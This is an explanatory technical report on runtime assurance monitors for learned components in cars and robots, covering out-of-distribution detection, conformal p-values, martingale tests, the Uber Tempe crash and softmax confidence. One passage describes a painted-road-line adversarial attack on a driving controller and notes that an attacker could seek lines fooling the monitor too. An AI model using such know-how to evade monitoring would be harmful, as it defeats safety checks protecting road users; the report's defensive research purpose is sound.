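# Assurance monitors for learned components and how they detect unknown situations

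## How a learned component can fail unnoticed

An assurance monitor runs alongside a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, and signals when confidence in that component's output is low. Engineers also call such a part a "learning-enabled component", or LEC. Most of the research concerns cars, underwater vehicles and other robots, known as cyber-physical systems (CPS) because their software controls physical machinery. Usually machine learning supplies only some of the parts. For example, a neural network may estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, while hand-written software controls the brakes.

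In *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a training set is finite, so it may leave out situations that the system will meet in operation. In such an unknown situation, the component may produce an unacceptable output, and the rest of the system may not detect it. As a partial remedy, they proposed "assurance monitoring", which means watching the component continuously and clearly indicating whenever confidence in its output is low. A "safety controller" may then take over and do something safe, such as slowing the vehicle. They required that engineers design and verify this controller independently, so that they can still build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work, and the term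 became established in the agency's Assured Autonomy programme.

One of their examples shows how limited a training set can be. They wanted a neural network to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline on the seafloor by turning camera images into a heading. For training data, they ran a conventional planner, which could read the pipe's true position from the simulator, over many pipe layouts. They ran each layout twice, the second time with random disturbances, so that the data would include moments when the vehicle was badly placed. But the seabed was always flat, the water was always clear, and the pipe never changed size or colour. A pipe of another colour in murky water is an unknown situation for this network, however many layouts it has trained on.

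A learned component can also fail in operation after good test results. Vanderbilt University, where the group works, says monitors are needed because a low average error in training is not necessarily a good measure of whether the component is correct in operation. The average covers only recorded cases, so it doesn't reflect errors in cases that nobody recorded.

### Why nothing raises an error

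The parts of such a system pass messages to each other, and each connection carries a declared type of message. The underwater planner sends a heading, a vector of three numbers, which a conventional controller turns into commands for the fins. A heading that leads away from the pipe still has the right type and numbers in the right range, so the controller steers by it.

During development, Hartsell and colleagues could easily see the error by comparing the network's heading with the ideal one from the simulator. The vehicle has no simulator at sea, so it can't make this comparison. Engineers call the correct answer the *ground truth*, and it is almost necessarily missing at run time, because a vehicle with an independent and reliable source for the right heading would have little need for the network.

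When a program crashes or a camera loses its connection, messages stop arriving, and a simple timer catches that. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes silent failures from more visible ones in ordinary software. It calls a failure silent if the program does not detect it and a user without special knowledge of the application would not recognise it. For example, a function that should return a city's ZIP code might instead return an error message, a malformed code, or the well-formed code of another city, and only the last looks entirely normal.

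They then sorted 83 failures that users had reported from desktop and web applications, all hard to find by testing before release. In 14 cases the program signalled the failure, in 25 it crashed, and the remaining 44, or 53 percent, were silent. None of these programs was a learned component, so the percentage does not carry over to learned components. It is probably also too low for the programs studied, because the data include only failures that someone noticed and reported. This report uses *unnoticed failure* for an unacceptable output that the rest of the system accepts as good.

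### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The car's software sorted every object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the class determined what goal, if any, the software assigned to the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already located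 it. But whenever the object's class changed, the software stopped considering its earlier tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still and left lane, alternating |
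| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it lost the record of her movement that would have shown this. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the braking its design allowed to prevent the collision. It then delayed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because it feared that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. An audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

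The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A sensor error, or even trouble recording data, could make the software hand over control with an audible alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. The wrong classifications triggered no such alert. Each was a valid value, and path prediction used it as given.

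Some of these failures came from design decisions rather than machine learning, including the rule about tracking history and the lack of any provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also found that the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive. It criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

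Still, the repeated changes of class were a usable warning. The class had already changed several times by 2.6 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42, even within the software's own braking limits. A monitor that counted class changes might have raised an alarm in time. This crash doesn't show how often such a monitor would also have raised alarms on uneventful trips, and Uber's concern about false alarms applies fully to it.

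### What each kind of training leaves for a monitor

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) uses a simulated emergency brake with two learned components, which were trained in different ways. The first estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. The second sets the braking force from that estimate and the car's speed, so any error in the distance estimate is passed to the second component.

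The distance estimator is trained by *supervised learning*. Developers start with pairs (x, y), here an image x and the true distance y, and adjust the network until its output for each x is close to the matching y. In the Vanderbilt toolchain, the design software that Hartsell and colleagues described, developers first run experiments to collect the data. They then train the component on the data, and may train a monitor at the same time. Finally, they run the whole system with the component in place. The monitor can compare each new input with the fixed data set left from this process. Developers can also hold some pairs back from training and use them later to test the monitor on familiar cases.

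The braking controller is trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which nobody supplies correct answers. The component acts, the real or simulated environment responds with a new state and a reward, and training adjusts the component to collect more total reward. The toolchain repeats this for a set number of episodes, each with a maximum length, then switches learning off and evaluates the resulting *policy*, a learned rule that maps the system's observations to its actions. In their review of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that such a component is difficult to monitor because there are no labels, and because what counts as unfamiliar depends on how the system interacts with its environment, often over a sequence of inputs.

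Training itself produces data, but much of it comes from early versions of the policy that braked badly. The finished policy and its *rollouts*, which are recorded runs from start to finish, are more useful. Vanderbilt University makes the same distinction in its description of the toolchain. Monitors for supervised components come from the training data, and monitors for reinforcement learning come from the trained components.

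Some policies are trained by supervised learning. The underwater planner, for example, learned from the recorded headings of a conventional planner through *imitation learning*, so it has a fixed data set like any other supervised component. Vanderbilt also counts the monitors themselves as learned components, and each has a finite training set of its own.

### How operation departs from training

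Engineers specify in advance the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its *operational design domain*. For the car in Tempe, the domain covered routes that Uber had mapped, speeds up to 45 mph and any lighting, but no highways, heavy rain or snow. A check on the domain alone would not have detected a problem, because the crash happened inside it, on a dry road at less than 45 mph, on a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

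Hodge and colleagues use a traffic sign detector for the European market to explain why a learned component can fail. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign because it lies outside the operational design domain. It may also fail on a rare European sign, which lies inside the domain but appears in only a few training images. Finally, it may miss a sign that had enough training data, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score at the expense of that sign. The first two errors come from unfamiliar inputs, but the third can occur on a familiar one.

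When conditions change as a whole, statisticians describe this as a shift between the probability distributions for training and operation. Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different distribution than the training data. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each correct answer occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input.

In a *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Cai and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system trained on daylight images but used at night. The distance to the car ahead does not depend on the light, so the correct outputs are the same, but the network was never fitted to night images. The cause can also be in the machine itself. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings, and a software module that works in Celsius when the system expects Fahrenheit.

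In a *label shift* P(y) changes while P(x|y), the appearance of the inputs for a given answer, stays the same. Suppose the training images cover all distances equally, and the car then spends its days in dense traffic where nearly every gap is short. If the network happens to be poor at short distances, an error that hardly affected the average in training now turns up all the time. (Hodge and colleagues use the term more widely and include the arrival of entirely new classes.)

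In *concept shift*, P(x) stays the same but P(y|x) changes, so the old answer to a familiar input is now wrong. Cai and colleagues imagine new regulations that change how vehicles are built, causing a braking system trained on the old vehicles to misjudge the safe braking distance. If the distribution of images is unchanged, a monitor that uses only images cannot detect the shift. Adding the component's output does not help, because the component computes it from the same image. The monitor would need some information about the true answers. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by testing a variant, "label concept shift", in which P(y) stays fixed instead of P(x). The new vehicle shapes then change the images too, which a monitor could detect.

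### The parts of a monitor and its measures

Monitors use very different methods, but most have the same parts. A monitor reads a *signal*, reduces it to a number called the *score*, and compares the score with a *threshold*. If the score crosses the threshold, the monitor raises an *alarm*, which should lead to a *response*.

The monitor of Cai and colleagues uses the camera image and the distance that the network predicts from it. A second network reconstructs the image, and the monitor scores the difference between the image and its reconstruction, giving extra weight to the pixels that most influence the prediction. It then computes a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual this score is compared with the scores of familiar images. A running statistic adds up the evidence from one image to the next and triggers an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. Their method does not cover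 how to respond to the alarm. Hodge and colleagues list the usual options: call a human, switch to a safe fallback, or collect the case and update the model later.

They also distinguish monitors built into the component from monitors that engineers wrap around it as separate algorithms. A built-in monitor saves computing time, but its quality depends closely on the quality of the component it checks.

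Three measures describe how well a monitor works. The *false alarm* rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong. The *miss* rate is the probability of no alarm when something is wrong. The *detection delay* is the time between the onset of the problem and the alarm. Moving the alarm threshold improves one measure but worsens another, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify both rates, as a false positive rate of X percent at a true positive rate of Y percent (the true positive rate is one minus the miss rate), rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector".

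A monitor's false-alarm rate has to be low because the monitor makes decisions so often. The camera on a small test car used by Hartsell and colleagues delivers 30 images a second. If a monitor judged each image separately and raised a false alarm on one percent of them, it would go off about 18 times a minute. This is why Cai and colleagues accumulate evidence over time. But doing so delays the alarm, and at the speed of the car in Tempe, a car travels about 20 metres during each second of delay.

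All three measures also depend on whether "something wrong" means an unfamiliar input or a wrong output. The same monitor may look excellent at detecting unfamiliar inputs and mediocre at detecting wrong outputs.

Without ground truth, a monitor cannot observe wrong outputs directly, so it has to check something that tends to accompany them. For the emergency brake, it can check whether the camera image resembles the training data, how certain the network is of its distance estimate, or whether the braking policy behaves as it did in its successful runs. Instead of checking the component, it can predict whether the car is about to break a safety rule, such as a minimum distance to the obstacle. It can also check whether components agree, for instance whether the distance estimated from the camera image matches the radar measurement.

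## Checking whether the input resembles the training data

The most direct check uses only the input. The monitor measures how closely a new camera image resembles the component's training images and raises an alarm when the resemblance is too weak. It does not check whether the component's output is right.

The argument for checking whether an input resembles the training data is that good test results are evidence only about images like the ones tested. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that safety claims about a whole system hold only within its operational design domain, so engineers need to know when the system has left it. Engineers can rarely write a rule that detects this from a camera image, because nobody can define the boundary between light and heavy rain in terms of pixels. A neural network can instead learn from the training images what familiar images look like.

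Developers can train such a monitor on images they already have, without examples of failure or a list of things that might go wrong. While the car is driving, the monitor uses only the image, not the true distance to the obstacle, which the car doesn't know. It can work without access to the component's internal design, so it would work even if the supplier kept that design secret. In principle, it can also warn before a bad output affects the brakes.

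### Scoring how strange an image is

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) turned this idea into a working monitor in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They first divide the familiar images into two sets. They train the monitor on the larger one, the *proper training set*, and keep the other, the *calibration set*, out of training. A network usually does slightly better on images it has trained on, so if the monitor compared new images with those, even ordinary new images would look strange. The calibration images are also ordinary, but the monitor hasn't trained on them, so the comparison is fair. In practice, developers can train the monitor on all the component's training images and record more under the same conditions for calibration.

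Next, the monitor needs a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how strange an image is relative to the training data. Adding up the image's distances from the k most similar training images gives such a score, but takes too long. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) tried it with 8,160 training images and k = 10 in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, an extended version of the earlier paper. Each new image took about two seconds, while the camera delivered one every 50 milliseconds. They therefore use neural networks, which don't need the stored images after training, and compare two kinds.

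A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its encoder turns the image x into a probability distribution over short codes z, which here are lists of 1,024 numbers. Its decoder turns a code back into an image x̂. Training adjusts both to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image well from the encoder's codes. In the second, KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It keeps the distribution of codes for each image, q(z|x), close to a standard bell curve, p(z). Since the network has practised only on familiar images, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The nonconformity score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, added up over all pixels:

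α = ‖x − x̂‖²

An autoencoder learns to compress images, and any ability to spot strange ones is a by-product. *Deep support vector data description* (deep SVDD) trains a network for that very purpose. The network φ turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and training pulls the points for the n training images towards a fixed centre c. It minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖²

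The second sum runs over the network's weight matrices W and keeps the weights small, and λ sets how much this matters. After training, familiar images should lie inside a small ball around the centre, which mathematicians call a hypersphere when there are more than three dimensions. Unfamiliar images should land further out, so the score is the squared distance from the centre:

α = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

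A network could get a perfect training result by sending every image to c, but it would then detect nothing. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos leave out bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds regardless of the image, and avoid activation functions with an upper and lower limit. Before this training begins, they also fix c at the average position of the training images.

### From scores to p-values

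A raw score means little until the monitor compares it with the scores of the calibration images. The *p-value* of a new image is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange:

p = (number of calibration images with αᵢ ≥ α) / (number of calibration images)

Suppose there are 2,040 calibration images. If 1,020 of them score at least as high as the new image, p is 0.5 and the image is ordinary. If only 20 do, p is about 0.01. The monitor needs to store only a sorted list of calibration scores, so this step takes hardly any time.

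P-values of this kind come from *conformal prediction*, which guarantees a limit on false alarms. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.01, it should do so on no more than about one percent of familiar images, whichever nonconformity score the developers chose. A poor score will make the monitor miss strange images, but it won't increase false alarms.

The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same whatever their order. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes what can come next. Consecutive video images are not exchangeable because each looks much like the one before, which limits how useful the guarantee is on a moving car.

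A small p-value may occur because the image is unfamiliar, because it is a rare example of familiar conditions, or because the training examples were not independent of each other. Cai and Koutsoukos expected single p-values to cause too many false alarms, so they combine several.

### Adding up the evidence

For familiar images, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A *martingale* test checks this by having an imagined gambler bet that the p-values will be small. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each p-value multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller ε means a bolder bet. If the p-values are evenly spread, this factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. With ε = 0.2, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by about 8, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to about a third.

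To avoid having to choose ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average over all its values. The result is the *simple mixture martingale*, with one factor for each p-value:

M = ∫₀¹ εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … dε

For ten p-values of 0.01, the product inside the integral is ε¹⁰ × 10^(20(1−ε)), and M is about 1.8 × 10⁸, which has a natural logarithm of about 19. For ten p-values of 0.5, the product is ε¹⁰ × 2^(10(1−ε)), and M is about 0.2. One of the monitors in the paper raises an alarm when the logarithm of M exceeds 14. If this is the natural logarithm (the paper doesn't give the base), ten p-values of 0.01 easily trigger the alarm, while ten of 0.5 leave the logarithm far below the threshold.

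Mixed cases show what the test gains and what it costs. One p-value of 0.01 among nine of 0.5 gives an M of about 0.4, so one odd image causes no trouble. But if the remaining p-values are 0.5, nine of the ten have to be as low as 0.01 before the logarithm passes 14. The monitor has to wait for them, unless the p-values are much smaller still. (An image stranger than every calibration image has p = 0, which would make M infinite. A working program therefore needs a minimum value for p, for example by counting the new image among the calibration images.)

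The SVDD monitor takes its p-values from the last N images. The camera records 20 images a second, so ten cover half a second. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as log M exceeds a threshold τ.

The autoencoder can produce N p-values from a single image by drawing N codes from q(z|x), rebuilding a slightly different version of the image from each code, and scoring each version. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos argued that these p-values are independent and evenly spread when the image is familiar. They corrected this in 2022. Because the codes all come from one image, the p-values are neither independent nor evenly spread, though they should still be large for a familiar image.

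Because this M describes only one moment, the autoencoder monitor also adds up evidence over time with a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum Sₜ exceeds τ. Each image adds its log M to the sum, and δ is subtracted each time. One tested setting is δ = 6 and τ = 156. If every image has a log M of 19, the sum grows by 13 per image and passes 156 after thirteen images, or 0.65 seconds. Ordinary images have a log M below 6, so they bring the sum back down to zero.

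### The emergency brake in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on a simulated emergency braking system with a distance estimator and a braking controller. Cai and colleagues used a similar system a year later. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favoured stopping one to three metres short of the stopped car.

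CARLA has a rain setting from 0 to 100. The training set for the distance estimator and both monitors contained 8,160 images recorded with rain between 0 and 20. The calibration set contained another 2,040 images recorded under the same conditions. On test images, the estimator was wrong by 0.56 metres on average. The rain setting changes only the images, not the car's grip, so if heavier rain causes a crash, it must do so through the images.

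In a run with familiar rain, the car started 97.56 metres behind the car in front at 96.84 km/h and stopped 1.98 metres from it after seven seconds. In another run, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds, and the error of the distance estimate then grew to almost 11 metres. The controller had no other source for the distance, so it failed to stop the car before it hit the one in front. Both monitors reacted as the rain grew heavier, with the p-values falling and the martingales growing.

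The autoencoder also reacted in the familiar run when, after about five seconds, the car passed a speed limit sign that it couldn't rebuild accurately. The p-values dropped and recovered only when the sign was gone. This is what Hodge and colleagues describe as a region inside the operational design domain that the training data cover poorly. The SVDD monitor reacted less, partly because it doesn't rebuild the sign.

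For the main test, they simulated 200 runs. Rain started at a setting between 0 and 10 and increased at a random rate for a few seconds. It stayed below 20 in 108 runs and exceeded 20 in the other 92. They measured the delay from the moment it passed 20. For each N, they report two threshold settings, which the table gives in order:

| Monitor | N | False alarms in 108 runs | Misses in 92 runs | Average delay (seconds) | Median run time per image |
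|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.99 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.97 | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.92 | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.76, 1.04 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.72, 0.89 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.66 | 2.2 ms |

These almost perfect results come from favourable conditions. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images, and they describe no separate set of runs for this search. If they used the same 200 runs, the counts partly reflect the tuning. The number of runs is also small, so even without any tuning, zero false alarms in 108 runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 36, at 95 percent confidence.

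The search also weakens the claim that such a monitor needs no unfamiliar examples, since a delay can be measured only on runs that become unfamiliar. In the 2022 version, Cai and Koutsoukos say that developers could set the thresholds from familiar data alone, but that some unfamiliar data help to tune them better. The tuning matters because, when they chose settings for zero false alarms, three of the six settings for these two monitors each missed one of the 92 runs. For SVDD with N = 10, raising the threshold from 14 to 15 caused a miss.

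The delay is just under a second, and the car covers at least 25 metres in a second at its starting speed. Some of this delay does no harm, because the distance estimate is still good when the rain setting has only just passed 20. It's less clear whether the alarms came in time to prevent a collision, because Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each simulation at the first alarm and so never tried handing over to a safer controller.

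Finally, the autoencoder is slow. With 20 samples it takes 75 milliseconds per image, but a new image arrives every 50, so it would fall half a second further behind with every second of driving. Cai and Koutsoukos describe the run times as much smaller than the sampling periods, which is true of SVDD but not of this setting. On the newer computer they used in 2022, the same setting still took 65 milliseconds. SVDD is clearly the better choice on this test. It takes less time than the distance estimator itself, which needs about 4 milliseconds, and with a window of ten or more images it also raised the alarm sooner than the autoencoder.

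### Painted lines and a real road

Besides heavier rain, which changes the whole camera image, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a small, deliberate change, using an attack that other researchers had designed. The attackers paint two black lines on the road, positioned to make a self-driving car follow a path they choose. The target was a controller that comes with CARLA and turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. It had learned by imitating 14 hours of human driving.

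Cai and Koutsoukos had only 633 images without attacks for this controller's monitors, and used 506 for training and 127 for calibration. The images showed left turns, right turns and straight driving at noon, under clear or cloudy skies. They then ran 105 attacks on a right-hand corner, varying the position and angle of the lines. The car crashed in 69 of the attacks. The method flagged all 105, with p-values close to zero.

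Nobody had shown the monitors a painted line before, so this is good evidence that they can work without examples of the problem. But Cai and Koutsoukos give no false alarm rate for this controller, and with so few training images the rate might be high. They also could not tell from the images which 69 runs ended in a crash and which 36 did not. The attackers had designed the lines to mislead only the controller. Someone who knew about the monitor might look for lines that fool both, and Cai and Koutsoukos leave such attacks to future work.

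In the extended version, Cai and Koutsoukos moved from the simulator to recordings that Ford made on real roads. A network estimated how much the car's heading was changing from the camera images. The 3,556 training images and 889 calibration images came from a single drive under cloudy skies, on a freeway with overpasses and bridges. The unfamiliar runs came from a residential area in sunny weather. Cai and Koutsoukos report that the two basic monitors raised no false alarms in 50 familiar runs. Of the 18 settings they tried, three missed one of the 50 unfamiliar runs each, and the others missed none. Average detection delays were between 1.4 and 1.9 seconds, longer than in the simulator because this camera took only seven images a second.

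So the method isn't limited to computer-generated pictures. But the task was easy, because both the weather and the type of road had changed, and a street lined with houses looks very different from a freeway. A harder test would use the same freeway on a day with slightly more rain.

### Taking the component into account

A monitor that looks only at the image gives every pixel the same weight. If the autoencoder fails to rebuild the leaves on a roadside tree, the score goes up, even if the tree has no influence on the distance estimate. Cai and Koutsoukos addressed this in 2022 with *saliency maps*, which give each pixel a weight s according to its influence on the component's output. The autoencoder's score then becomes the average over all pixels of

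s × (x − x̂)²

For SVDD, the researchers multiply the image by the map before passing it to the network. In the rain test, using the map increased the autoencoder's average detection delay from about 18–20 images to 21–24. They consider the later alarm more appropriate because the weighted monitor is less sensitive to slight extra rain that hardly affects the distance estimate. However, the method is no longer black-box, because computing the map requires access to the component's inner layers.

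Cai and colleagues had gone a step further in 2021 and built the component's output into the autoencoder. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the codes for all images lie around the same bell curve, p(z). Their "VAE for regression" also predicts the distance c to the obstacle, and training moves the codes for each distance to a place of their own, p(z|c). It maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)) − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))]

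The new middle term keeps the predicted distances close to the true ones in the training data. The output therefore affects the nonconformity score through both the arrangement of the codes and the weights on the pixels. The same network can estimate distance and serve as a built-in monitor.

They trained this network on 15,920 images with light rain and used another 3,980 for calibration. Then they tested three kinds of change, with and without weights on the pixels. The ranges in the table cover their different settings, and each count is out of 50 runs:

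| Change | False alarms, unweighted | False alarms, weighted | Misses, unweighted | Misses, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain (30 to 100) | 0 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No training images from 15 to 45 metres | Not reported | Not reported | 11 to 14 | 2 to 3 |
| Lead car twice the normal size | 0 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Distances missing from the training data were the hardest to detect. A car at 30 metres probably looks enough like a car at 14 metres for an autoencoder to rebuild it fairly well, even though the distance estimator never learned that distance and makes large errors on it. Weighting the pixels helped a lot here, but it also caused false alarms in 6 to 8 percent of familiar runs. This is probably because the car in front fills more of the picture as it gets closer, so more pixels count towards the score.

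The table doesn't show whether including the output helps, because both versions include it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their results show no significant improvement over methods that use only the input, so the case for the more complicated network is weak for now. They call for another experiment to demonstrate the benefit.

The Vanderbilt group could try other scoring networks without changing the rest of the method. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, extends the design to components that sort inputs into classes. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, add an "adversarial autoencoder" as another scoring network and list airport images and an autonomous underwater vehicle among the test cases.

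### Naming the unfamiliar feature

An alarm alone doesn't help the rest of the system choose a response. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) wanted a monitor that also identifies what is unfamiliar about the image. They trained a network to steer a simulated car from camera images. When they set the rain to 60 percent, higher than in training, the network steered incorrectly and the car crashed into a side wall. They argue that if a monitor could identify rain as the cause, the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar instead of the camera.

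The difficulty is that an ordinary autoencoder mixes everything up in its code. Rain and brightness each affect many of the numbers in z, so no single number stands for rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues use a β-VAE, which gives the second term of the training objective an extra weight β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Raising β above 1 penalizes the code more heavily for carrying information. At a suitable value, a few numbers in the code carry most of the information about the scene. If β is too high, the whole code becomes uninformative. In one example, this already happened at 1.9.

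To find a suitable β and a suitable length for the code, they train one autoencoder after another and calculate the *mutual information gap* of each:

MIG = average over features f of (I₁ − I₂) / H(f)

Here I₁ is the amount of information that the most informative number in the code carries about a feature such as rain, I₂ is the same for the second most informative number, and H(f) is the feature's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. A large gap between I₁ and I₂ means that one number carries much more information about the feature than any other. An optimisation procedure uses the results so far to choose which combination to try next.

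They then match numbers to features. For rain, they collect training scenes that differ mainly in how hard it is raining. In each scene, they measure how far the distribution of each number in the code is from the standard bell curve. For a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this distance is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The numbers whose distance changes most from one image to the next within these scenes become candidates for rain, and the most sensitive candidate becomes the "reasoner" for rain. The candidates for all features together form the detector. The same distance is the nonconformity score, and the p-values and the martingale are computed as before, over a window of 20 images.

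This approach could also handle borderline cases better. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that monitors based on reconstruction error have trouble with images at the edge of the training distribution. Their monitor avoids this by scoring the code instead of the rebuilt image.

In return, developers need more information about their training data. They still don't need labels at run time, but someone has to record the rain, the brightness and every other feature that the monitor should identify. A simulator supplies these values automatically. The paper's second data set, nuImages, consists of real photographs taken from cars. The labels are often vague and give no values for features such as rain. Several features also tend to change at once from one photograph to the next. A person therefore had to choose the thresholds for sorting these photographs into groups, a step the authors hope to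 automate.

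## Checking how certain the component is

A monitor that compares images can raise an alarm over something that doesn't affect the output, as with the speed limit sign that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild. It can also fail to raise an alarm when an image is familiar but hard to read. Traffic sign data sets include images only 15 pixels wide, in which a 60 is easily mistaken for a 50 or an 80. The case for monitoring certainty is that the rest of the system needs evidence of whether a particular output is reliable, and the component's own calculations contain some.

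A neural network calculates its output in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its *activations*. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) assumes that activations close to the output are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. If so, an unusual activation close to the output matters more than an unusual pixel, because the network has already filtered out much that is irrelevant to its task. The network computes the activations anyway, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

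Most of these methods are for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. The emergency brake's distance estimator outputs a single number without a probability, so it would need a different method, such as a version of conformal prediction that puts an interval around the number.

### The highest class probability

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score z. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one:

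pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The class with the largest share becomes the output, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when that share is below a threshold such as 0.9. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this signal as a baseline in 2017, and researchers still compare new monitors with it. Correct answers tend to have a higher maximum share than wrong ones, as Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) note in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*.

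However, a share of 0.99 doesn't mean that the network is right 99 percent of the time. The shares must add up to one over the known classes, so a network whose only classes are digits must divide the full share among them, even when the input is a picture of a shoe. The exponential function also exaggerates differences between scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 2 give the first class a share of 0.993, as do scores of 0, −5 and −8, because the shares depend only on the gaps between scores. Training rewards a high share for the right class on the training images, but, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, it doesn't train the network to be less confident about new kinds of input.

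Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, tested the shoe example on a large scale. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, then gave one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95. Henzinger and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained to recognize three kinds of clothing. It gave most images of those three kinds a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the rest, and it tended to do the same for images of a fourth kind that was not in its training data.

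*Temperature scaling* reduces the exaggeration by dividing all scores by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 3, the share of 0.993 in the example above falls to 0.79. Cheng and colleagues found that this setting, with an alarm threshold of 0.6, caught a large part of the clothing while still accepting the digits. They also warn that clothing alone doesn't represent all unfamiliar inputs well. A threshold that works for shoes, for example, may not work for badly scanned letters.

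### Disagreement within an ensemble

One network may be confidently wrong, but several networks are less likely to all make the same confident mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to measure uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of networks that do the same task. Developers can train the same design several times from different random starting values. The copies all learn the same answers for the training images, but training does not make them agree on other images.

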